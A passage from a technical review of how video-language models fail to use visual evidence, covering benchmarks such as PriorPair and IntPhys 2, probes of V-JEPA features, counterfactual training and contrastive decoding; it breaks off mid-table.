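Sparse sampling matters most for long videos. Song and colleagues examined 30 benchmarks whose videos averaged at least five minutes. Accuracy rose by five points or more on 18 of them as the number of frames increased from 32 towards 600, and on 9 it was still rising at 600. Some test prompts hide sparse sampling as a cause of wrong answers. Under the TOMATO prompt in *The Shape of Time*, the model must guess even if the frames are insufficient and may not answer that the question is impossible to determine.

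Sparse sampling probably doesn't explain the camera-movement results, because a steady zoom is visible in any two frames that are far enough apart. Sethuraman and colleagues tried clips with up to 600 frames and zooms of up to 3x, and even the strongest models stayed at about 15% to 20%.

Training experiments can show that a model overlooked usable evidence. *ORDO* (2026) trained models on questions whose answers depend on frame order, and trained control models with shuffled frames. TOMATO scores rose by 14 to 22 points in three models. On questions about speed and frequency, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 16% to 69%, so the frames must have contained much of the evidence. Before training, the model answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" to only 9% of the speed questions. Both kinds of training raised this share to about two thirds, but only the model trained on ordered frames could distinguish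 acceleration from deceleration.

Models can also fail to use motion at different stages of processing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sethuraman and colleagues' linear probes identified camera movement from the encoder's output only 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and did no better in later layers, so the encoder apparently never captured it well. Probes that distinguished forward from reversed clips, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, were right 73% of the time on the encoder's output, 68% at layer 9 of the language model and 51% at layer 18.

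Sethuraman and colleagues take this to suggest that the language model receives the direction of time and then overrides it. The encoder result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe received the frames' vectors in order and could compare them itself. Kim and colleagues' probe reached 65% even with SigLIP, which encodes each frame separately. The decline within the language model is more informative, but the probes there read only the last visual token, so the direction of time may still have been present at other positions.

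## Reporting the expected physical event instead of the observed one

When shown a clip of a ball rolling past a row of dominoes and leaving them standing, GPT-4o said the ball knocked them down. In another clip, the dominoes fall although the ball never touches them, and GPT-4o said the ball had transferred kinetic energy to them. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both errors to expectations overriding what the video shows.

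The near miss is physically ordinary, but the model reports an expected event that did not happen. When the untouched dominoes fall for no visible reason, the model invents a cause for this impossible event. This kind of explanation can get the outcome right (the dominoes did fall) while hiding that something strange happened.

Zhao and colleagues also ran two small experiments on VideoLLaMA3, an open video-language model. The model correctly identified the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about it in a single frame, so the evidence was available to it. Training it on physics questions made its answers worse, because it then used correct physical concepts to describe a collision that never happened. These are single examples, so they can't show how common either result is.

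### PriorPair: eight ways to defy an expectation

Zhao and colleagues built PriorPair to measure both errors. It contains 828 matched pairs of videos, which last four seconds on average. One video in each pair follows the expected course of events and the other departs from it. They used 660 pairs for training and 168 for testing.

Six of the eight categories show impossible events, and the model must say whether the video is physically valid. The other two show possible but unexpected outcomes, and the model must say whether a named event occurred, such as a foot touching a football. The last three columns give pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both verdicts right:

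| Category | Example of an unexpected video | Test pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL2.5-8B after PhyAR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A walking person jumps between positions | 17 | 12% | 0% | 47% |
| Causal reversal | A vase shatters before it falls | 17 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Existence | A covered ball vanishes | 9 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Identity | A dog becomes a sheep | 10 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
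| Dynamics | A toy duck starts moving with nothing pushing it | 49 | 39% | 4% | 43% |
| Constraint | A campfire burns underwater | 25 | 36% | 8% | 16% |
| Near miss | A ball passes beside the dominoes | 22 | 23% | 18% | 45% |
| Consequence arrest | A hammer hits glass without breaking it | 19 | 42% | 58% | 79% |
| All | | 168 | 33% | 13% | 46% |

Editors made some of the unexpected videos by reordering or erasing parts of existing footage, and video generators such as Kling produced others. Three experts then reviewed every pair.

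Zhao and colleagues also measure the gap between a model's accuracy on the two kinds of video:

relative prior bias = 100 × |A⁺ − A⁻| / (A⁺ + A⁻)

Here A⁺ and A⁻ are the model's accuracies on all the expected and all the unexpected videos. The bias is 0 when the two accuracies are equal and 100 when the model is always wrong on one kind of video.

InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was right on 98.8% of expected videos and 13.1% of unexpected ones, which gives a bias of 76.6. VideoLLaMA3 scored 97.6% and 14.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest pair accuracy of any model without special training, at 32.74%, and GPT-4o had 30.95%. All eight open models had pair accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing.

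### Correct observations followed by wrong verdicts

The models had to answer in three parts: an observation of what happened, a physical explanation, and a verdict. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether InternVL2.5's observations stated the decisive fact in each unexpected video, such as the gap beside the dominoes. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

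| | Impossible events (127 videos) | Possible but unexpected events (41 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation correct | 9 | 15 |
| Verdict correct | 7 | 15 |
| Verdict wrong after a correct observation | 6 of 9 | 1 of 15 |

InternVL2.5 reached a wrong verdict in 66.67% of the cases where it had correctly observed an impossible event. This published figure rests on only nine cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%. The model misjudged 120 impossible events in all, and in 114 of them it had not correctly stated the anomaly. Only a small share of its errors therefore came from explaining away an anomaly it had described.

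When an event was possible but unexpected, a correct observation nearly always led to a correct verdict. The errors came when a model described the usual event instead. In one clip, a hand stops short of a cabinet handle, but a model without the special training said the hand grasped it.

These counts don't show whether InternVL2.5 failed to detect the anomalies or detected them but described something more familiar. The language model generates the observation as text, so a prior can affect it as easily as it affects the verdict.

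### PhyAR: training on both versions of an event

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy, PhyAR (Physics-Anchored Reasoner), which trains a model to write the observation first, then the explanation, then the verdict. It also puts both videos of a pair into the same parameter update, so that the model learns from two similar scenes that need different answers. Training changes only small sets of added weights in the connector and the language model, and leaves the encoder unchanged. *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) also trains models on matched pairs of videos, using 144,000 video-question pairs.

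Pair accuracy rose from 13.1% to 45.8% in InternVL2.5 and from 13.7% to 41.7% in VideoLLaMA3. Accuracy on the expected videos fell to 92.3% and 84.5%, while scores on a general video test barely changed. InternVL2.5 reached 29.2% when trained on unpaired videos with verdicts alone, 34.5% when pairing was added, and 36.3% when written observations and explanations were added instead. When Zhao and colleagues kept the written reasoning but paired each expected video with an unexpected one from a different scene, it reached 42.9%. Most of the benefit of pairing therefore came from including both kinds of video in each update, and less from matching the scenes.

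Some of the improvement may not reflect better perception. After training, InternVL2.5 correctly called 56 of the 127 impossible events invalid, but it had described the anomaly correctly in only 34 of those cases. The other 22 correct verdicts could come from a greater tendency to answer "invalid".

The editing may also have revealed which videos were invalid. The unexpected videos in the coherence and causal reversal categories were made by cutting up footage and reordering the pieces, which can leave visible jumps. A model could learn to call any video with such a jump invalid. InternVL2.5 went from none to 19 of the 34 pairs in these two categories, but only from 2 to 4 of the 25 constraint pairs.

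### IntPhys 2: the bias moved, but detection hardly improved

A test from another source can show whether PhyAR taught models to detect impossible events in general. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,416 computer-generated videos that test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another.

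The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either goes straight or changes course. Going straight is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when the brick is there. A model therefore has to combine the ball's motion with the presence or absence of the brick to judge whether the event is possible. Something also hides part of each event, or the camera turns away, so the model must retain information from earlier frames.

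The main part of the test has 1,012 videos, half of which show physically impossible events. The majority vote among three human viewers was correct for 96.4% of the videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6% and GPT-4o 53.8%. Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs with different settings, so these scores overstate the models' typical performance.

Zhao and colleagues gave the same 1,012 videos to their models before and after PhyAR training:

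| Model | Possible events correct | Impossible events correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.48% | 6.92% | 50.20% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, told to write observations first | 85.57% | 12.65% | 49.11% |
| InternVL2.5-8B with PhyAR | 45.45% | 56.72% | 51.09% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 80.24% | 17.79% | 49.01% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, told to write observations first | 83.00% | 16.60% | 49.80% |
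| VideoLLaMA3-7B with PhyAR | 54.74% | 49.80% | 52.27% |

With PhyAR, InternVL2.5's detection rate for impossible events rose from 6.92% to 56.72%, but it also failed to accept about 55% of the possible events, so it distinguished poorly between the two. Random guessing on 1,012 videos typically lands within 1.6 percentage points of 50%. The trained model's 51.09% is inside that range, and VideoLLaMA3's 52.27% is slightly above it.

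Zhao and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that the reduction in bias carries over to another test, but a model that answered at random would also have almost no bias.

Telling the untrained models to describe the video first did not consistently help. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) tested models on 400 synthetic scenes, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy, but it also sometimes led models to reject what a scene showed because it broke physical laws.

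### TRAVL: following objects through the video

Another approach is to give the language model better information about motion. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) added two attention steps between the encoder and the language model. One relates the patches within each frame. The other uses a tracking program to link patches along each object's path, so the model can compare a ball with itself a moment later. They trained these steps and the connector on 3,482 videos with 19,708 question-answer pairs.

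They tested the result on their own benchmark, ImplausiBench, which has 150 real videos and 150 generated ones. Each generated video starts from the same frame as a real one and then shows something implausible, such as an object floating or vanishing. The scores below are for an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, when it only had to label each video plausible or implausible:

| Version of LLaVA-NeXT | Real videos correct | Implausible videos correct | Average |
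|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 10.0% | 54% |
| Trained on the same data without the new steps | 45.3% | 83.3% | 64% |
| With attention within frames only | 53.3% | 84.7% | 69% |
| With attention along paths only | 52.0% | 82.7% | 67% |
| Full TRAVL | 57.3% | 84.0% | 71% |

As with PhyAR, training made the model much more likely to call any video implausible. Unlike PhyAR on IntPhys 2, it also raised average accuracy well above chance. But when the model had to explain its judgment, people rated its answer correct for only 52.7% of the implausible videos.

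It is also unclear what the model learned to detect. In both the training and test data, the plausible videos were real and the implausible ones were generated, so a model could succeed by recognising the look of generated footage. Attention within single frames worked almost as well as the full method, which fits that explanation, though some violations, such as a deformed object, are visible in one frame. Plausible generated videos would be a useful control, but Motamed and colleagues discarded about 70 generated clips that were either plausible or showed no movement.

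Before any of this training, frontier models from 2024 and 2025 had the same tendency. Human raters accepted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for all of the real videos but only 41.3% of the implausible ones. They accepted GPT-4o's answers for 84.7% of the real videos and 32.7% of the implausible ones. Guessing from the wording can't explain much of this, because Motamed and colleagues had revised the benchmark's multiple-choice answers until language models did poorly without the videos.

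### Newer models

Newer open models still tend to judge events as possible. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL recognised 76% of the possible events in IntPhys 2 but only 24% of the impossible ones. For InternVL3.5, the figures were 99% and 1%. On GRASP, an older test with 4,096 videos, both models recognised more than 94% of possible events and about 2% or fewer of impossible ones.

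Wang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. Their system retrieves three similar events from TRAVL's training videos and adds the relevant physical rules and a list of signs to check to the prompt. On GRASP, it raised Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy from 48% to 58% and InternVL3.5's from 50% to 57%. With so many videos, those gains are too large to be chance, so the method did more than change the models' bias. But InternVL3.5 then recognised only half of the physically possible events as possible, down from 98%. On IntPhys 2, both models stayed below 54%.

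Results for newer frontier models are harder to compare. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average score for correct answers among six models, at 0.50 out of 1, and GPT-5.5 did best on problems that required measurements. But that benchmark tests physical problem-solving, and a model can fail it even when its expectations don't override what it sees. PriorPair's frontier baselines are at least a year older than GPT-6 Astra, which outperformed human volunteers on Song and colleagues' difficult video questions and may also do much better than those baselines on near misses.

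### Reasons other than priors

A model may misjudge an edited or generated clip because the decisive event is hard to see. Zhao and colleagues gave most models 16 frames per video, and a brief contact or disappearance can fall between frames. Generated footage may also blur the important detail. But visual artefacts alone don't explain well why the untrained models lean towards calling videos possible, because signs of editing should make a model more likely to call a video impossible.

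On IntPhys 2, the evidence may already be weak before it reaches a language model. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that linear probes on V-JEPA 2, a predictive video encoder with no language model, separated possible from impossible events only about 58% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55% to 68% for probes on several video encoders and video generators.

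*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) measured how irregularly an image encoder's features changed from frame to frame. This measure identified the impossible video in a matched pair 59% to 62% of the time with individual encoders and 93.3% of the time with four encoders combined. The combined result would suggest that the visual features do contain the evidence needed to detect impossible events. However, such a large jump needs replication, and choosing between two matched videos is easier than judging one alone, which the language models had to do.

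Weak evidence and a strong prior can also produce the same answers. Suppose that one video in 1,000 shows an impossible event, and that a blurry clip raises that probability 20-fold, to about 2%. A sensible observer would still answer "possible". That answer is a poor strategy in these tests only because half of their videos show impossible events.

Yes-or-no questions can't separate the two causes, because every wrong answer about an unexpected video is also the expected answer. Questions with more options can help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on altered still images and separated errors that matched the usual version of the image from other errors. The matching errors were much more common across many models and subjects. However, the prompts in its main tests mentioned the usual version, which may have encouraged those errors.

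Zhao and colleagues tried a more direct check on the dominoes, showing the model the decisive frame and asking only whether there was a gap. If the model detects the gap in that frame but still reports a collision from the full video, the error can't be explained by a failure to detect the gap. Repeating this check for all 22 near-miss test pairs would show how often the model's report contradicted evidence it could detect.

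## When a world model's knowledge does not reach the language report

On IntPhys 2, linear probes barely separated possible from impossible events in V-JEPA 2's features, so those features would have given a language model little information for telling the two apart. By contrast, a simple probe can recover a moving object's speed from a V-JEPA encoder, yet a language model attached to the same encoder may do no better than guessing on questions about speed.

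### Learning from video without captions

A world model is trained to predict how a scene changes. V-JEPA, a family of video encoders from Meta, learns this from video alone. During training, the system hides regions of a clip, each covering part of the picture for several frames. The encoder turns the visible regions into feature vectors, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the feature vectors of the hidden regions.

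Suppose a hidden region contains a ball in flight. A good estimate depends on where the ball was and how fast it was moving, but not on the exact pattern of the grass behind it. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the encoder leave out such details. This training uses no captions, so it doesn't connect the features to words.

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) points out that a person can't check V-JEPA's output by looking at it, because the model produces vectors rather than video. To find out what the vectors encode, developers have to attach something that decodes them, and a language model is a convenient choice. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on video questions from combining its encoder with a language model, even though the encoder was trained without text.

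The encoder in Kim and colleagues' V-JEPA-LM turns 32 frames into 9,216 patch vectors. A connector merges each block of 3 by 3 patches and passes the results through a small network. Training changes the connector and the language model but not the encoder, so the encoder represents speed as well after training as before.

### Following speed from the encoder to the answer

Kim and colleagues built 540 test items from 180 clips. Each item shows the same clip twice, one copy above the other. Both copies have the same number of frames, but one may cover a longer stretch of the footage, which makes its motion look faster. The model must classify the upper copy as faster, slower or the same speed, so guessing scores 33.3%. The speed ratios (1.6, 2.5 and 4) did not occur in training.

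They trained one model with about 2 billion parameters on captions and ordinary questions, and another on the same material plus questions about altered clips. Linear probes then tried to read the correct answer at each stage:

| Stage | Ordinary training | With altered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe after the connector | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe at the answer position in the language model | 47–54% | 96% from layer 18 on |
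| The model's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

With ordinary training, the connector passed on nearly all the readable information about speed. Much less of it was readable at the position where the language model forms its answer, and the answer didn't reflect even that. When the researchers changed a clip's speed, the model gave the same answer as before in 89% of cases. (The drop inside the language model may look larger than it is, because the first two probes read a grid of tokens and the later ones read a single vector.)

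The failure was specific to speed. After its full training, the same model correctly answered 97.1% of questions about direction in mirrored and reversed clips, and 92.4% of questions about simulated camera movements. It had evidently learned from captions and ordinary questions to use some of the motion information in the encoder's features.

The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them to this task, whereas the language model had never seen two copies of a clip stacked together. But unfamiliarity with the format can't explain everything. On speed questions from the TOMATO benchmark, which use ordinary videos, training with altered clips raised accuracy by 62.9 points. A similar model whose early training included about 21,000 examples with words such as "faster" or "slow motion" still scored only 36.1% on the stacked clips.

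### Separating content from change

To explain why altered clips help, Kim and colleagues compare the features of a clip, z(v), with those of a transformed copy, z(Tv). The transformation T might reverse the clip, mirror it or change its speed. Reversal puts the last moment first, so they line up the matching tokens before comparing them. They then split the features into two parts:

c = (z(v) + z(Tv)) / 2

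d = (z(v) − z(Tv)) / 2

The original clip's features are c + d and its copy's are c − d, where c is the content they share and d is the change that distinguishes them. For example, if the clip's features are (5, 2) and the copy's are (5, −2), then c is (5, 0) and d is (0, 2).

Now suppose a question has two possible answers and the transformation swaps the correct one. Treat the model's log-odds for the first answer as a weighted sum of the features. Let m be the part that comes from the content and k the part that comes from the change. The log-odds are m + k for the original and m − k for the copy. To get both right, the model needs a positive number for the original and a negative one for the copy, so k must be larger than the size of m. The training loss has the same effect, as these invented values show:

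| m, from content | k, from change | Log-odds for the clip and its copy | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and −1 | 0.63 |

A model that answers confidently from the scene alone has a higher loss than one that is completely undecided. For any fixed k, the loss is lowest when m is zero, so training pushes the model to ignore the content and use the change. Training on ordinary captions doesn't have this effect, because a model can often predict them from the content.

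The proof assumes that the model can adjust its use of content and change separately. If the two overlap in the features, even the best possible answer may still depend partly on content. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how much of the squared log-odds came from the change. On the new speed ratios, the change accounted for 2% with ordinary training and 98% with training on altered clips.

### Counterfactual supervision and its results

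In a kind of training called counterfactual supervision, a program alters video clips. For example, it reverses a clip of someone opening a rice cooker and changes the correct answer to "closing". It mirrors, speeds up or repeats other clips, or cuts them off before an action is complete. These examples made up about 6% of the training material.

Most examples do not come in explicit pairs. For those about speed, the program only makes each scene equally likely to appear with each answer, so the scene alone does not reveal the answer. Explicit pairs seem to make answers more consistent. In a separate experiment that kept different versions of the same scene together, the model got both versions right in 96.7% of the unseen speed pairs, compared with 84.4% when every scene appeared only once.

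As a control, the researchers trained the same language model with SigLIP, the frame-by-frame encoder, which learned from images paired with text. These are the results at the end of training:

| Encoder | Training | New speed ratios | Average of 12 benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Ordinary | 33.3% | 61.5 |
| V-JEPA | With altered clips | 98.7% | 66.0 |
| SigLIP | Ordinary | 35.9% | 58.5 |
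| SigLIP | With altered clips | 55.7% | 62.1 |

SigLIP improved much more slowly on speed and was still at 34.8% when V-JEPA had passed 90%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how each encoder represents a change of speed. They measured how consistently re-timing moves the features of different clips in the same direction, where 1 means perfect agreement and random directions give about 0.001. V-JEPA scored 0.08 and SigLIP 0.0016. VideoMAE, which predicts hidden pixels, scored 0.63, so V-JEPA's training method isn't the only one that produces a consistent representation of speed.

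The average gain with V-JEPA was 4.5 points, but about 70% of it came from two of the twelve scores, TOMATO and the video part of Vinoground. On the speed questions in existing benchmarks, the gain was 38 points. General knowledge didn't change. The large gains were therefore mostly limited to questions that depend on the kinds of change the training covered.

### The direction of time and the direction of motion

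*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found a similar gap. It tested whether people and models could tell if a video was playing forwards or backwards, using events that can't naturally run in reverse. People were right 89.2% of the time. Probes on two V-JEPA encoders scored 85.0% and 88.8%, and a probe on InternVideo2, another video encoder, scored 81.1%. InternVideo2VL, a full vision-language model from the same family, scored 50.0%, even after training on the task.

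In this case, the connector was a large part of the problem. InternVideo2VL uses a Q-Former, in which a fixed set of learned queries collects information from the visual features. When Han and colleagues trained new models with different connectors, those with a Q-Former stayed near 50%. A simpler connector that kept all 16 time steps and merged only neighbouring patches reached 95.1% with 1,024 tokens. With 256 tokens, it scored 92.0%, while a connector that merged time steps instead scored 78.8%. A connector can therefore prevent visual evidence from affecting the answer, but these results don't show whether the Q-Former discarded the information or only made it harder to learn from.

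Aligning the encoder with text caused a further loss. The probe score of 81.1% came from a version of InternVideo2 trained on vision alone. After further training on video and text, a probe on the final layer scored 49.5%. Developers usually attach the language model after this stage, so the gap between 81.1% and the full model's 50.0% may have arisen partly inside the encoder.

*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler judgement, whether a shape in a synthetic video moves left, right, up or down. Probes on LLaVA-Video-7B read the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the encoder, 96.5% after the connector and 95.3% at the answer position, but the model answered correctly only 27.6% of the time, when chance was 25%. Unlike the speed information in V-JEPA-LM, the direction was still easy to read where the model formed its answer, but the model failed to connect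 it to the right option.

Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's instruction data depend on direction of motion. After they trained the model on 100,000 synthetic videos, it scored 99.7% on simple shapes but only 61.0% on cut-out objects moving across real backgrounds. The model's internal signal for direction was weaker in the harder videos, and strengthening it raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points.

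This shows that the signal affects the answer. But the researchers looked up each video's true direction and strengthened the signal for that direction, which would tend to favour the right answer anyway. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a faint signal was the main problem.

### Why fluent output is no evidence of faithfulness

Suppose a language model attached to V-JEPA writes, "The arm moves slowly towards the cup." It may have taken "slowly" from the encoder's features, or it may have written it because arms usually slow down near cups. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases. In Bayes' rule,

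p(fluent report | faithful) / p(fluent report | unfaithful) ≈ 1,

so the fluency of a report should not change anyone's estimate of whether it is faithful.

Even accuracy on ordinary tests is limited evidence, because a high average can hide a specific weakness. The V-JEPA model with ordinary training averaged 61.5 on the video benchmarks, the highest among the open models of its size that Kim and colleagues tested, yet its answers about speed were close to guesses.

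A language model can also describe a scene correctly from its own priors when the encoder has captured little of it. People may then make the opposite error and credit the world model with an understanding that came from text. Liu calls this the attribution problem.

#### What a probe can and cannot show

A sceptic could reply that the probes don't show what the encoder "knows" either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network can hold information from earlier processing that its later steps never use.

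Several experiments support this reply. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes could read the number of objects from certain final-layer tokens of an image model, but patching those tokens did not change the model's answer. Patching middle-layer tokens did change it, even though probes could read little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features used by both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features used only by the probe.

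*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion in speech. Replacing the information most closely tied to the answer raised the rate of changed answers by up to 0.36 over a random replacement. Replacing other decodable information raised it by at most 0.021.

Failed probes are just as easy to misread. Han and colleagues' probe on DINOv2 scored exactly 50.0% on the direction of time. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, and the probe takes a weighted average of the tokens without using their order, so it must give the same answer to a video and its reversal. The score therefore doesn't show whether the order of the frames could have revealed the direction.

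A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always picks the first option, even though its score for the second option perfectly tracks the truth. This probably matters little for speed, because Kim and colleagues found that with ordinary training only 2% of the squared log-odds came from the change.

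The language model gave the same answer in 89% of cases when the speed changed, which is enough to show that its answers about speed were mostly ungrounded. The sceptic is right that decoding speed from V-JEPA's features doesn't prove that V-JEPA uses speed in its own predictions, but this conclusion doesn't depend on whether it does. The probe also shows that the evidence was available to the language model, so better use of the existing features could fix the problem.

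An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe. In the V-JEPA model trained with altered clips, Kim and colleagues removed eight directions associated with speed from every visual token. Accuracy on accelerating and decelerating clips, including ones played backwards, fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing a random part of the features with the same energy lowered accuracy only to 97.2%, so the model was using those directions. On the stacked clips, though, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 91.5%, so the model must also have had other ways to judge speed.

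### Physical variables inside video world models

How encoders store physical variables could explain why eight directions were not enough. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of a version of VideoMAE. They used simulated videos of a ball with known speed, acceleration and direction, along with matched pairs of possible and impossible events from the original IntPhys test.

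Probes could read speed from the earliest layers and direction from about a third of the way through the network. At that same depth, their accuracy at telling possible from impossible events rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95%. This accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. A connector that reads only the last layer may therefore miss some of the physical information the encoder computed earlier.

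Joseph and colleagues then blocked attention between nearby patches and moments in the layers where direction emerged. The share of variation in direction that a probe could explain fell from 97% to 14%. Accuracy at recognising impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at recognising objects in still images barely changed. This shows that the encoder computes direction partly through local comparisons across space and time.

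Adjusting the features along a single probe's axis to change the represented direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees. Adjusting dozens of dimensions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. Speed was also spread over many dimensions, which fits the finding that removing eight of them in V-JEPA-LM had only a partial effect.

But each of these experiments measured the outcome with a probe, so the results don't show that V-JEPA's own predictions of where the ball goes would be different after the change. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets out to test this in another kind of world model by changing its hidden state and checking whether its later predictions change accordingly. A similar test on V-JEPA would give better evidence of whether the model uses the variables that probes can read.

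### Leaving less room for the language prior

Another approach is to limit what the language model can add. Liu proposes converting the encoder's features into a small set of symbols and giving the language model only those. In a first experiment, a program assigned V-JEPA 2's features to eight symbols without labels. The mix of symbols differed reliably between kinds of action, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action, out of a possible 3. Liu has not yet attached a language model. A model given so little information would have to rely even more on its priors to write a detailed description.

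*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a frozen model that represents videos and sentences in the same space, then trains a predictor to estimate the video features that would follow a robot's possible actions. The frozen model scores how well each predicted future matches an instruction, so the method doesn't need a text generator. In simulation, it completed 87% of 288 tasks with new instructions and images.

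This kind of system can't invent details in a report, because it only scores sentences someone supplies. Its scores still depend on what its features contain, and text alignment reduced the information about time that could be read from InternVideo2's features. The simulated tasks mostly tested whether the robot chose the right object and destination, so they don't show whether the features distinguish fast movements from slow ones.

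### Testing whether the words follow the physics

A more direct way to judge a language model's report is to change a physical variable and check whether the description changes with it. For example, one could double the speed of a ball in a clip, keep everything else the same, and ask the model to describe both versions. Only the description of the speed and anything that depends on it should differ. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) applies the same standard to generated video, requiring changes in the parts of a scene that the altered factor affects and none elsewhere.

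Combining this test with a probe helps to locate a failure:

| Does the probe's reading change? | Does the description change correctly? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The description follows the variable, though perhaps through a different signal |
| Yes | No | The information is present but doesn't reach the description |
| No | No | The encoder missed the change, or the probe did |
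| No | Yes | The description uses information that the probe missed |

Counterfactual supervision cut the share of pairs given the same answer from 89% to 1% on constructed speed items. Natural videos were harder. Kim and colleagues collected 1,350 existing benchmark questions whose answers should change when the video plays backwards. Their 4-billion-parameter model answered both versions correctly in 47.7% of cases, compared with at most 31.9% for other open models of that size. It gave the same answer to both versions in 27.3% of cases.

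Changing the video tests whether a report is grounded, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the internal representation while leaving the video alone. Lee and colleagues came close to this when they strengthened the signal for the true direction. A more demanding test would replace the signal for "left" with the one for "right" while the video still showed an object moving left. A faithful report would then give the direction as "right", even though that would be inaccurate. If the model still output "left", its answer must depend on something other than the altered signal.

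## Changing how a model answers so that it uses the image

If a model calls a green banana yellow even though its internal vectors encode green, developers can try to correct the answer without improving the model's vision. They can change how it scores the next word, put worked examples in the prompt, edit its internal vectors or train it further. A higher test score afterwards may mean that the model has become better at telling green bananas from yellow ones (discrimination), or that it now favours a different answer whatever the image shows. Such a shift in favoured answers explained most of PhyAR's apparent success at detecting impossible events in IntPhys 2.

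### Contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a method that requires no training. The model processes each question twice, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noisy copy makes the model rely more on its priors. In one example, the more noise they added to a picture of a black banana, the less likely the model was to answer "black". Subtracting the scores for the noisy copy should therefore weaken the prior's influence:

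new score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the noisy image

The scores are logits, and α is usually 1. With invented scores for a green banana under a kitchen lamp, the calculation is:

| | Score for "green" | Score for "yellow" | Probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Noisy image | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Contrasted, α = 1 | 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 | 73% |

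If the noise removes all the visual evidence, the prior alone gives green log-odds of −3, and the real image adds 2. The method counts the image's evidence twice and the prior once, so the contrasted log-odds are −3 + 2 × 2 = 1.

Contrastive decoding helps only when the image is more reliable than the prior. Suppose a yellow banana under a greenish lamp produces the same scores as a green banana would. Ordinary decoding then correctly answers "yellow", and contrastive decoding changes the answer to "green".

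The method also depends on how the noise affects the model's scores. If the noisy copy still shows the banana clearly, the two sets of scores are nearly equal and the subtraction changes little. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports that noise sometimes fails to induce a hallucination, in which case the subtraction can make the right answer less likely. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared other distortions, such as lowering the resolution, and found that they generally worked better when they left the model less certain of the next word.

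To keep the subtraction from promoting nonsense, the method also discards any token that, with the real image, has less than a tenth of the top token's probability. At this setting, it can't correct the strongest priors, because it discards "green" whenever "yellow" is more than ten times as likely with the real image.

#### What the higher scores came from

Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in photographs. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5, always taking the model's most likely answer. The last two rows below follow from their published figures, because half of the objects are present:

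| | COCO photographs, random absent objects: ordinary | Contrastive | GQA photographs, adversarial absent objects: ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 54.0% | 63.3% |
| "Yes" when the object is present | 76% | 85% | 85% | 91% |
| "Yes" when the object is absent | 2% | 8% | 23% | 35% |

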